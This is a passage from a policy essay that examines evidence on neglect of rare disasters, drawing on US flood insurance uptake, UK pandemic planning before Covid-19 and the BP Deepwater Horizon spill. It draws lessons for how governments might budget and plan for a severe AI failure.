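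Likelihood also affects which scenarios are included in the library, before anyone counts them. The library has no alien invasion scenario, presumably because the team considered one too implausible. Some judgement of that kind is unavoidable, though it is easier to decide whether a scenario is plausible than whether its probability is 0.1% or 0.01%.

This view is harder to apply to budgets. Mengesha and colleagues expect any broad set of scenarios to require far more capabilities than a government can afford, and they say that their ratings give an order of priority but don't show how to allocate money. They recommend beginning with inexpensive steps, such as naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Starting there postpones the harder decision of how to divide the budget. A finance ministry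 deciding between AI containment and flood pumps needs to know how much good each would do, which depends partly on how often the country would use them.

Finally, if likelihood doesn't matter, anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster has a claim on public money. Official lists already tend to grow because nobody wants to have left something out, as one witness told the House of Lords committee. Planning for consequences that different disasters share limits the problem, since a new disaster adds no cost if existing capabilities would deal with it. But planners still have to consider probability when a disaster needs its own equipment or legal powers.

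But the planner doesn't need an exact figure. An official who can't settle on 0.1% might still be confident that the annual risk of a severe AI failure is between 0.01% and 1%. The $200,000 package would then be worth buying anywhere in that range, even if it averted only 0.1% of the loss. Only the value of the $20 million plan and the $500 million addition depends on where in the range the true figure lies, because their break-even points fall inside it. The official could buy the package now and limit the argument about likelihood to the two expensive plans.

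## What flood insurance shows about neglect of small risks

In laboratory experiments, some people will pay nothing to avoid an unlikely loss, even when they know the odds. But they stand to lose only a few dollars. Homeowners deciding whether to buy flood insurance face a similar choice with a house at stake, so their decisions are a better test of whether people who judge a risk small protect themselves less than their own estimate warrants.

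The United States has unusually good data on how homeowners respond to small flood risks. Ordinary home insurance doesn't cover floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy, nearly always from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. Federal maps show which homes are in the high-risk zone, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, and the programme keeps a record of every policy it sells. It has often charged too little for the risk, which has left it about $20 billion in debt to the Treasury (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025, *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*).

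### How much flood damage goes uninsured

*Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) compared the insurance on 92.3 million single-family homes with each home's expected flood damage. The damage estimates came from a First Street Foundation model that simulates floods from rivers, heavy rain, tides and storm surges, then converts the water depth at each house into a repair cost. About 6 million homes had some expected damage, totalling $24.4 billion a year. Insurance would leave 70% of that, or $17.1 billion, uncovered.

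Going without insurance can be sensible if the price is too high, so the researchers looked separately at 2.18 million homes where a year's premium was no more than the expected damage. In standard economic theory, anyone who dislikes risk should fully insure such a home, because the insurance pays for itself on average and removes the danger of a ruinous loss. Yet 88% of these homes had less than full cover. The average shortfall was $7,208 of expected damage a year, though the median was $1,661.

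| Homes where full cover is worth its price | In the high-risk zone | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 742,000 | 1.43 million |
| Share with any flood insurance | 69% | 25% |
| Share with less than full cover | 80% | 93% |
| Share of expected damage uninsured | 52% | 84% |

The 88% figure is too high as a measure of neglect, because nearly a quarter of the underinsured had bought $250,000 of cover, the most the federal programme sells, and would have needed a private policy to get more. The 60% of owners who had no flood insurance are better evidence of neglect.

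The true gap could be larger or smaller than these figures. Federal records don't give the addresses of insured homes, so the researchers assumed that the riskiest homes in each area had the most cover, which makes the estimated gap as small as possible. But they also selected homes where the model's damage estimate was at least as high as the premium. If the model is wrong about some homes, this selection favors those whose risk the model overstates, and some of their owners may have been right not to buy insurance.

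The study also uses First Street's estimate of the risk, not the owner's. Some owners may have gone without cover because they underestimated their flood risk, as the homeowner in the earlier example did, rather than because of crowding out.

### What owners believe about their risk

Insurance Journal (2026) reports a survey in which 62% of wealthy homeowners with no flood insurance on their main home gave low risk as a top reason. The survey is weak evidence of neglect because an insurer carried it out and some of the owners may have been right about their risk.

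Mapping errors provide a better test. In *Mismeasuring Risk*, Mulder (2021) studied high-risk homes that officials had wrongly classified as low-risk because of outdated elevation data and flood models. The owners underestimated the danger, did less to protect their houses and bought less insurance, even though the error substantially lowered their premiums. They seem to have believed the official classification and acted on it.

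Beliefs about climate change may also affect underinsurance. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found less underinsurance where more people expected global warming to harm them personally. A 10% higher share of such people was associated with 28.5% less underinsurance, or 18.1% less after the researchers also accounted for education and party registration. Two experts questioned the link in *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say* (Rahim, 2025), and one said there were "a bazillion other reasons" why people don't buy flood insurance.

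The objection is reasonable, because places with different views on climate also differ in many ways that researchers cannot fully measure. *Climate Risk Perceptions and Demand for Flood Insurance* (2021) partly answers it by using the fact that partisan disagreement about climate change widened after the 2016 US election. Where insurance was voluntary, a one-standard-deviation fall in the share of adults who believed in global warming reduced demand by 26%. This makes it more likely that beliefs affect purchases. But a climate sceptic who expects few floods and buys no insurance is acting consistently, so the link is poor evidence of crowding out.

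Homeowners do not always underestimate the risk of a flood. A door-to-door survey in Rhode Island by Bakkensen and Barrage (2017) found that residents did, but Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, found that people in New York City's floodplain overestimated the probability of a flood. Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the city in 2012, may help explain the difference. The New York researchers also asked residents whether the chance of a flood was below their threshold level of concern. Those who said yes tended to think a flood less likely and less damaging, so it is hard to tell whether they were ignoring a risk or thought it was small.

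### The probability at which people start to pay

An experimenter can separate those explanations by giving everyone the same odds. In an online experiment, researchers asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine having €60,000 in the bank and a €240,000 house in an area that could flood. A flood would do €60,000 of damage, and the government would pay for none of it. The researchers asked what the homeowners would pay for full cover at each of nine yearly flood probabilities, presented in ascending order from 1 in 10,000.

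The researchers excluded 59 people who refused to pay anything at any of the nine probabilities, because their answers gave no information about thresholds. Of the remaining 982, 79.7% would pay something at 1 in 10,000. With those 59 included, about a quarter of all participants would pay nothing at those odds.

Most of these homeowners therefore had a threshold far below 0.1% a year, the probability that the official in our example gives to a severe AI failure. However, an offer of €1 counted as paying, even though the expected loss at 1 in 10,000 was €6. An offer therefore shows that a homeowner took some notice of a small risk, but not that they would insure adequately against it. The participants were also given the probability and had to respond, whereas in ordinary life a homeowner can go for years without thinking about floods.

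Participants who worried about flooding at their own home started paying for protection at lower flood probabilities, as did those who expected to regret being uninsured if a flood came. These associations were statistically clear, but they explained little of the variation between people, and they don't prove that making someone worry would lead them to start paying at a lower probability. Nearly half of the participants were inconsistent at least once, offering less for protection when a flood was more likely. When the researchers excluded these participants, the associations with worry and regret became stronger.

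Income and education had no detectable effect on the threshold. This doesn't contradict the earlier laboratory finding that business students who had studied probability bid close to the expected loss, because general education is different from training in probability. An official's university degree is therefore little reason to expect them to take a 0.1% risk seriously.

### How the effect of a flood fades

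In a town with decades of flood records, one more flood should barely change anyone's estimate of flood risk. Gallagher (2014) tested this in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, using nationwide records of large regional floods and insurance policies. The number of insured homes in flooded communities peaked about 9% above its previous level, then steadily declined until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Floods didn't affect premiums, so prices can't explain the change.

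The rise and fall in insurance after a flood is surprising because one more flood should only slightly change an informed resident's estimate of the risk. If a town has had five floods in 50 years, a resident who knows the full record would put the yearly chance at about 10%. A flood the following year would raise that to 6 in 51, or about 12%. A resident who remembers only the last five years, all of them dry, would go from zero to one in six, or about 17%. Gallagher found that a model in which people used the previous 50 years of records couldn't reproduce the rise and fall, but that the pattern was consistent with people giving recent floods more weight.

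Insurance purchases also increased in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with one that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. Homeowners who were carefully revising their estimates of the risk would respond more to a flood in a similar place, so these purchases look more like a reaction to the news.

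The decline may have causes other than forgetting. New residents may never have known about the flood, and insurance did fall back faster in communities with growing populations. The law also contributes to the initial rise by requiring people who receive federal disaster aid to buy flood insurance. In *Voluntary Purchases and Adverse Selection in the Market for Flood Insurance*, Bradt, Kousky and Wing cite hurricane research that found this rule increased the number of policies by about 5%, while other causes added only 1.5%. The increase had disappeared three years later. The rule is less likely to explain the extra policies in communities that saw the flood only on television.

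Households often drop their flood insurance even when there was no recent flood for them to forget. *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) reports that households typically kept new policies for only two to four years between 2001 and 2009. By contrast, Resources for the Future's *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* found that close to 30% of the policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. Both findings can be true because long-lasting policies accumulate. If 100 households buy insurance every year, and half keep it for two years and half for ten, the ten-year households make up only half of new customers but hold five-sixths of the policies in force at any time.

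People also end their policies when they move house, even if they haven't changed their minds about floods. The US Government Accountability Office, in *National Flood Insurance Program* (2021), avoided this problem by following addresses instead of households. Among newly purchased homes in the high-risk zone whose owners took out a federal policy in 2014, 28% no longer had one by the end of 2019. Some of those owners had probably paid off their mortgages or switched to private insurers, so fewer than 28% may have become uninsured.

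### Debt and price

Some owners have a financial reason to go without insurance. If a flood does $100,000 of damage to a $300,000 house with a $280,000 mortgage, the owner can pay for the repairs or stop paying the mortgage and leave. Leaving costs the owner $20,000 of equity and a good credit record, and in many cases the lender bears the rest of the loss. In those cases, insurance would save the lender more than the owner.

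Liao and Mulder (2024) tested this idea in *What's at Stake?* by studying 267 US metropolitan areas during the housing boom and bust of the 2000s. House prices changed suddenly, mostly because of land values, while flood risk and rebuilding costs did not. A 10% rise in prices increased the number of insured homes by about 3%, and insurance fell again when prices did. The effect was stronger in states where the law makes default less costly for borrowers, and for homes exposed to rare, severe floods, which are the most likely to leave an owner owing more than the house is worth. Some apparent neglect of rare disasters is therefore a rational response to debt, much like that of the company in an earlier section whose shareholders could lose no more than its total value.

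Debt can't be the whole explanation, because many people who own their homes outright are uninsured too. According to a commentary published on PreventionWeb after Hurricane Harvey, only 20% to 30% of homes without mortgages in high-risk zones had flood insurance. Uninsured owners may have savings or be counting on federal aid, but Bradt and colleagues note that federal grants to households average only a few thousand dollars.

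Price also has a modest effect. Bradt and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in the premium reduces the chance that a household buys insurance by about 0.3%. If the same relationship held for large changes, halving the price would raise the share of insured households outside the high-risk zone from 2.2% to only about 2.7%.

In October 2021 the federal flood insurance programme began charging new customers according to the risk to each property, which raised many premiums. Gourevitch and colleagues compared areas facing larger increases with those where premiums were due to rise by 8% or less. By October 2024 the number of new policies had fallen by 11% to 39%, depending on the size of the increase, and the number of existing policies by 5% to 13%. Where premiums rose most, the number of new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of areas and by 32% in the richest. Some households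 may have moved to private insurers, but the gap between poor and rich areas suggests that many people on low incomes couldn't afford the new prices.

Still, Amornsiripanitch and colleagues calculated that the owners of 84% of underinsured homes would come out ahead on average by buying flood insurance, even if they paid almost the highest premium in their neighbourhood. Some families may be unable to afford this year's premium, but the researchers had no data on household wealth to show how many.

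### Why buyers seem to exaggerate the risk

People who do insure often buy more cover than standard theory predicts. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, examined the policies of 103,080 households in the high-risk zone. About 97% paid more than the expected value of their claims. At that price, a household with an ordinary dislike of risk should leave part of the possible loss uninsured, but 77% bought full cover. More than 94% also chose one of the two lowest deductibles (the part of a loss that the owner pays). A model in which households give small probabilities too much weight fitted these choices best.

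The 97% seems to contradict the evidence that flood insurance is cheap for the risk, probably because researchers measure risk differently. Gallagher notes that the programme charged most owners 30% to 40% more than its own estimate of expected damage, to cover running costs. But that estimate relied on maps that missed much of the danger from heavy rain, which First Street's model includes, so a premium can be above the official estimate and still be below First Street's.

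The overweighting is easier to reconcile with widespread neglect because everyone in the sample had bought insurance and later made a claim, so the data exclude people who dismissed the risk and went without. For example, 100 owners might each face a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and be offered insurance for $1,300. Sixty treat the chance as zero and buy nothing. Forty treat it as 3%, value the insurance at about $3,000 and buy it. A researcher who studied only the buyers would conclude that people treat a 1% risk as three times its true size, even though most of the 100 owners are uninsured and the average weight they give the risk is 1.2%.

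The same split between people who pay nothing and people who pay too much appeared in the poker-chip experiment. However, the insurance data would look the same if the sixty non-buyers believed their houses were safe, or had too little equity to care. Selection explains how overweighting and neglect can coexist, but it doesn't show how many non-buyers are neglecting a risk they accept is real.

Selection can begin when people choose a home, before they think about insurance. Bakkensen and Barrage found that people in Rhode Island chose homes partly based on their beliefs about flood risk. If the least worried people are the most willing to live near the water, people surveyed in flood-prone areas will be more complacent than the general population.

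### What the purchase requirement achieved

Flood insurance was voluntary until 1973, when Congress required it for homes in the high-risk zone that had federally backed mortgages. Lenders have to check that the borrower has a policy and keeps it for the life of the loan.

Bradt and colleagues estimate that 48.3% of households in the zone had federal flood insurance in 2019, compared with 2.2% outside it. Some of that difference reflects the higher risk inside the zone, so a better comparison is with homes in the zone that have no mortgage, which the rule doesn't cover. If 20% to 30% of those homes were insured, and about 63% of homes in the zone had a mortgage, as homeowners do nationally, then roughly 60% to 65% of mortgaged homes there were insured. The rule may therefore have at least doubled insurance among the owners it covers. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from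 different sources and years, but Liao and Mulder's results suggest that without the rule, owners with mortgages would buy less insurance than those without.

Even 65% is well short of universal compliance. GAO collected estimates ranging from 45–50% in the Northeast and Midwest to 90% in a sample with many new coastal homes, but considers none of them conclusive. Government auditors also found at least 3,870 federally insured loans from 2019, worth $940 million, on homes that lacked the required flood insurance. Blickle and Santos's *Unintended Consequences of "Mandatory" Flood Insurance* found that the rule also reduced mortgage lending, especially to people with low incomes or poor credit scores.

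The 1% boundary works much like the likelihood floor in Britain's risk assessment, since owners whose risk falls just below it don't have to insure. Homes outside the zone account for 69% of the expected damage that insurance would leave uncovered. Mulder's results suggest that the boundary may also mislead these owners, because people whose homes are mistakenly placed outside the zone conclude that they are safe.

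### What carries over to AI

Flood insurance gives some support to the claim that people neglect small risks. Many owners don't buy valuable coverage, even though both the premium and much of any flood loss would fall on them. But much of this underinsurance comes from mistaken estimates of the risk, debt and tight budgets. The best evidence that people neglect a probability they have been told still comes from experiments, in which a minority of participants do so.

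Two of the findings seem likely to apply to officials. If homeowners relax when a map puts them in a low-risk area, a ministry may relax too when a national risk register rates an AI catastrophe as unlikely. And if interest in insurance fades within a few years of a flood, a government that starts planning after an AI incident may let the plan lapse. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewed policies for homeowners, and a government could fund an AI plan for several years at a time.

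The comparison is less useful for judging whether an official is wrong to have no plan. A homeowner knows the price of a policy and roughly what it will pay, whereas an official may reject a contingency plan for AI because they doubt it would work. Researchers can also use decades of flood records to show that a particular owner's estimate is too low, but they have no such records for severe AI failures. Finally, homes in the high-risk zone have a 1% or higher chance of flooding each year, which is at least ten times the official's figure.

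Homeowners buy flood insurance for themselves, while an AI response plan is a public good that would protect people whether or not they had helped to pay for it. If a quarter of homeowners ignore floods, the rest can still insure themselves. A citizen who worries about AI can't buy a national response plan, so if the few officials responsible for one ignore small risks, the whole country has no plan.

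## What pandemic preparedness shows about high risk ratings

If low estimates keep governments from planning, a government should be well prepared for whatever it rates as its biggest risk. UK officials gave pandemic influenza that rating from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. Their record is therefore a hard test of the crowding-out claim, and it helps show whether a higher estimate would have produced better plans.

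### What the official estimate implied

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that there was a 3% chance of a pandemic in any given year, and that 750,000 people would die in the reasonable worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) quotes their note.

The 3% annual probability came from counting three influenza pandemics in the 20th century, and it amounts to about 14% over five years. Multiplying 3% by the worst-case toll of 750,000 gives at most 22,500 expected deaths a year, because the 3% also covers mild pandemics. The worst pandemic on record, in 1918, killed 200,000 to 250,000 people in the UK, according to a 2019 assessment released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). If only one pandemic in three reached the worst case and the others killed nobody, the expected toll would still be 7,500 deaths a year.

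A plan that averted 1% of those deaths would save an average of 75 lives a year, worth $525 million at the earlier figure of $7 million a life. The AI official's $20 million plan saves an expected $100 million a year, so by the government's numbers, the case for pandemic planning was stronger.

### What the UK had prepared

Ministers clearly took the 3% risk of a pandemic seriously enough to plan for it. The government published a national strategy in 2011, stockpiled protective equipment and ran a programme of exercises. Many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

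But the strategy was mostly about coping with mass illness. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in 2020. It asked public services to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It gave little attention to large-scale testing, contact tracing or quarantine, because it judged that keeping a new virus out of the country or containing it on arrival would almost certainly be impossible. Hallett calls such measures prevention, but they begin after an outbreak has started, so they belong in a contingency plan.

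In terms of the break-even formula, the planners accepted a substantial probability and an enormous loss, but assumed that *r*, the share of the loss they could avert by slowing the virus, was close to zero, so a higher probability would not have changed their conclusion. Hancock, who had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months when the pandemic began, later called this approach a "flawed doctrine" and a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He thought officials should have considered how to stop a pandemic, but also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

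The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that no Western finance ministry had planned for keeping a whole population at home for months, and that there was no point in a plan the country couldn't pay for. On this view, the way to prepare was to keep the public finances healthy. Hallett accepts that a detailed plan would have been little use, but thinks the Treasury could have worked out its main options in advance.

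Officials noted in 2018 and again in 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes. They had made none when Covid-19 arrived, and the government abandoned the strategy almost immediately. Nobody therefore knows how well it would have worked against the influenza pandemic it was written for.

### The disease that officials assumed would stay small

Covid-19 belonged under a separate heading in the risk assessment, for new infectious diseases other than influenza. Officials expected an outbreak of such a disease to kill very few people. The UK government's public *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* for 2015 gave a figure of about 100 deaths, and the classified assessments that Hallett examined had similar figures.

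| Official document | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 assessment | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2015 public register | 20,000 to 750,000 | About 100 |
| 2016 assessment | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK.

Even the highest estimate of likelihood could not have made up for such a low estimate of severity. Even if officials had been certain that a new disease would break out every year, they would still have expected only about 200 deaths a year, less than a hundredth of the 22,500 they could have calculated for influenza.

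The low figures came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, in which the UK had one confirmed case and no deaths. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called an outbreak on that scale probable, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse. According to an official description of the scenario, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an airborne disease might spread steadily from person to person. The scenario nevertheless assumed that infection control would contain the outbreak.

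The 2014 and 2016 assessments left out the severe version, but probably not because the assessors thought it too unlikely. The threshold for including a risk was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. Two dangerous coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002, so it would have been hard to argue that a coronavirus pandemic fell below that threshold. Several government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", but Hallett rejected this because of those two outbreaks.

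The evidence points to more ordinary reasons. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessments, said it lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. The experts had also declined to give a number for anything worse than SARS, so planners had no larger figure to use, which had much the same effect as a low estimate.

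From 2008 to 2019, the assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The government could not produce the plan when the Inquiry asked for it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. The only plans she received for SARS or MERS were interim ones held by public health agencies.

### What the 2016 exercises found

In February 2016, health officials ran Exercise Alice to test how England would handle a large outbreak of MERS. The scenario began with three imaginary patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

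The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, never assigned the actions to anyone. Staff partly completed some of them, but nobody wrote the briefing or the quarantine plan. Local councils would have had to help with any quarantine, but their national association did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was much larger. More than 950 people from government, the health service, local agencies and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. They concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, many of them about hospitals, social care and managing the dead. Because the scenario started so late, nobody practised stopping the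 virus early.

In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza and asked officials to look at a wider range of scenarios and at more radical ways to slow transmission. The record of the meeting doesn't mention the main conclusion of Cygnus. The committee never met again. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work, left both requests out of its plan, and missed its deadline of early 2018. It then went a year without meeting. In June 2020, several months into the real pandemic, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

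Hancock told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. The risk rating had led to an exercise, and the exercise to the board, which the minister took as evidence that the problem was under control. This gives reason to doubt that a higher risk rating will lead to better plans.

### Why the work kept stopping

Witnesses often blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team paused everything except that work and a few essential tasks. But the readiness board was already late by then, and the health department had put a study of quarantine in East Asia on hold by September 2016. Yellowhammer also helped, leaving the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and a better understanding of medical supply chains.

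Any one of these pauses could be reasonable. If a pandemic has a 3% chance of starting each year, there is a 97% chance that postponing the plan for a year will do no harm, whereas leaving the EU without a deal was an immediate possibility with a fixed date. But a Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the department change its priorities. If planning is paused for every such emergency, it may never be finished.

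A small annual probability can therefore crowd out planning even for a risk at the top of the register. This can happen without anyone dismissing the risk, if officials compare this year's chance of a pandemic with this year's other emergencies and do the same every year. Incentives could also explain these events, since a minister would have taken the blame within months for an unprepared exit. The Inquiry's evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the less likely event was also the less urgent one.

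### How outbreaks affect spending

In 2003, after SARS, the virologist Philip Mortimer warned against repairing weaknesses with "quick fixes each time an acute threat materialises". He wanted permanent laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. During the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, the government created a programme for highly dangerous infections, but its new centres for airborne diseases had only eight beds between them. The 2009 influenza pandemic, by contrast, was so mild that, in Hallett's view, it gave governments a false sense of security.

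Hallett's evidence is better on lost staff and attention than on budgets, but money also ran short. In November 2019, an official in Northern Ireland wrote that years of underinvestment had left its emergency planning branch "not fit for purpose". Even after Covid-19, the UK government published a new resilience framework in December 2022 with no new money for it, and the official in charge of crisis management told the Inquiry that funding might fall.

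Funding rose in March 2026, when ministers announced about £1 billion for health protection. According to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the money will help pay for large-scale testing and contact tracing and for stocks of testing chemicals. The government expects Covid-19 to cost it more than £376 billion. If a pandemic that expensive has a 5% chance of happening within five years, the expected cost is about £19 billion, so the £1 billion would pay for itself by averting a little over 5% of that cost. This counts only public spending, not lives saved. But the money will buy much less protection if the government lets the new services run down after a few quiet years, and voters tend to reward governments more for disaster relief than for preparedness.

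### Countries with recent experience

South Korea did much of what the participants in Exercise Alice had discussed. After its MERS outbreak, it built up spare hospital beds and isolation rooms, and organised public and private laboratories so they could expand testing quickly. It detected Covid-19 cases in January 2020 and rapidly found and isolated people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded testing quickly, quarantined exposed people, and restricted international travel early.

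Experience seems to explain this better than a risk rating does. Both places had been through a frightening coronavirus outbreak and believed they could stop another one. British officials had much of the same information. The Health Protection Agency reported in 2005 that contact tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. But the UK had had only one SARS case. American homeowners react to a local flood much as these two places reacted to their outbreaks.

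Comparing Britain with South Korea can't show how many lives similar preparations would have saved in Britain, because the countries differed in many other ways. But it is some evidence against the view that planning for rare disasters is mostly futile. Britain's detailed strategy for a single scenario was little help when a different virus arrived, and the government had to design its lockdown and build mass testing during the emergency. South Korea's laboratories and isolation rooms were useful even though nobody had seen the disease before.

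The American case is closer to the British one. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described too little money, confusion over which agency was in charge, and shortages of protective equipment that American manufacturers could not make up. The country's first Covid-19 case came about three months later, so officials had hardly any time to fix these problems, whereas the UK had more than three years after Cygnus.

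### What the UK had changed by 2026

Hallett made ten recommendations. A year later, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) listed two as closed, having set up a single ministerial committee for resilience and begun annual statements to Parliament. Ministers rejected three of Hallett's main proposals, at least in the form she wanted:

- She wanted one strategy covering every kind of national emergency. The government thought this would be "unwieldy" and wrote an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk instead.
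- She wanted the Cabinet Office to take over from individual departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. It now shares the lead with them.
- She wanted an independent body, established by law, to check the government's preparations. Ministers chose panels of outside experts, due to start work in April 2026.

*Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) notes that Hallett had called the independent body the most important of the ten recommendations. The health department failed to assign the actions from Exercise Alice, and nobody outside the department was in a position to ask what had become of them, which shows why she wanted such a body. The government will publish the new panels' recommendations and an account of what it has done in response, subject to secrecy rules, which may achieve part of the same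 purpose. Scottish ministers had delivered six of the nine recommendations that applied to them by July 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026).

The UK also held a much bigger exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, with thousands of participants from every part of the country. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* indicates that the simulated disease was an enterovirus, so planners no longer rely on influenza alone. Hallett wanted reports on exercises within three months, but the full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise.

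The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026. It sets out capabilities to build by 2030, but the government states that it is not "a plan for responding to a pandemic". The health department was writing a separate response plan for respiratory diseases. The UK's professional body for public health welcomed the strategy as an important step but asked for clearer governance and a sustainable workforce (FPH, 2026).

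### Whether a higher estimate would have helped

A higher estimate for influenza would probably have changed little, because influenza was already the government's top risk and doubling the 3% would have left it there. The obstacles to preparing were a belief that nobody could stop the virus, a shortage of staff, and the lack of anyone to insist that departments finish the work.

The rating still had some use. Influenza had a national strategy, stockpiles and a major exercise, while the disease that officials expected to kill 200 people apparently had no national plan. A higher *severity* estimate for that disease would have given planners a reason to prepare for mass testing and quarantine, though they might not have finished.

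The UK Government's 2026 register supports this reading. It puts the chance of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen ("disease X") at 5–25% within five years. The 3% a year in Hancock's briefing, or 14% over five years, is near the middle of that range. Officials' estimate of how likely a pandemic is has therefore hardly changed since 2018, but they now accept that a disease other than influenza could make half the population ill. For AI, this suggests that raising the official's 0.1% estimate may matter less than changing which failure the official has in mind. A department that pictures a brief chatbot outage will not prepare to shut down a system that has escaped control, however likely it thinks the outage is.

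## Why companies failed to plan for rare disasters

Companies should have a stronger reason than ministries to plan for rare disasters. An oil company that can't stop a leak has to pay for much of the damage, whereas a health department loses little itself if it never finishes its pandemic plan. Yet some companies had no working plan when a disaster happened. Their managers may have thought the event too unlikely to plan for, or may have had reasons not to look into it. Investigators have examined internal documents from BP, the Japanese power company TEPCO, and NASA, a public agency that relied on contractors, so we can compare what each organisation believed with what it prepared.

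| | BP, *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | TEPCO, Fukushima, 2011 | NASA, *Challenger*, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | A blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day | A tsunami of up to 15.7 metres | Loss of a shuttle once in 100,000 flights, or once in about 100 |
| Who held it | BP, in its spill response plan | TEPCO staff, who told senior executives in 2008 | Managers gave the lower risk, engineers the higher |
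| What they had prepared | A safety valve, and a relief well that would take months | Defences against a 5.7-metre tsunami | No escape system for the crew |
| What happened | 11 deaths and 4.9 million barrels spilled over 87 days | A tsunami of about 14 metres and three reactor meltdowns | All seven crew died |

### BP's plan for a larger blowout

The *Deepwater Horizon* was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, in water about a mile deep, when oil and gas burst out on 20 April 2010. According to Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), BP's response plan included a blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day and suggested that the company could handle one. The actual flow was about 55,000 barrels a day when BP finally stopped it.

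BP had no quick way to stop a deepwater leak. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by the campaign group PEER, says the plan had nothing on deepwater blowouts but listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, says BP's only tested methods were trying to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, and drilling a relief well to plug the leak from below. A BP executive expected the relief well to take about 100 days.

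Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, admitted that the company "did not have the tools you would want in your tool-kit" (Crooks, *BP ‘not prepared’ for deep-water spill*, 2010). He called the accident a "low-probability, high-impact" risk. He also wrote that the industry had long trusted the blowout preventer as its ultimate failsafe (Insurance Journal, *BP CEO*, 2010).

Trust in a last line of defence can make a disaster look much less likely than it is. Suppose a manager thinks that one well in 1,000 will blow out and that the blowout preventer fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an uncontrolled leak, but that figure is right only if the two failures are independent. At the BP well, the blowout itself made the preventer harder to close, because high-pressure oil, gas and sand wore down its parts. Engineers also spent nearly ten days trying to close one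 of its valves through the wrong control panel, because the rig's owner had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

BP had a lot of money at stake. It paid out tens of billions of dollars, and Fox News reported that Hayward later told an interviewer that lenders had "effectively closed" the capital markets to the company. BP was also large enough to pay, so limited liability doesn't explain much of its failure to plan. If the bill was $40 billion and equipment built in advance would have halved it, a company that put the chance of such a blowout at 0.1% a year should have been willing to spend up to $20 million a year on that equipment.

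Every company drilling in deep water could have used the same equipment to contain a spill, so each had a reason to let the others pay for it. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) summarises the commission's finding that both the industry and the government had invested too little in containing spills. Congress had never provided even half the money for spill research that it authorised in 1990. Oil companies had shown that they could share the cost when they set up a joint organisation to clean up surface spills after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker accident in 1989, but they hadn't yet had a comparable disaster in deep water.

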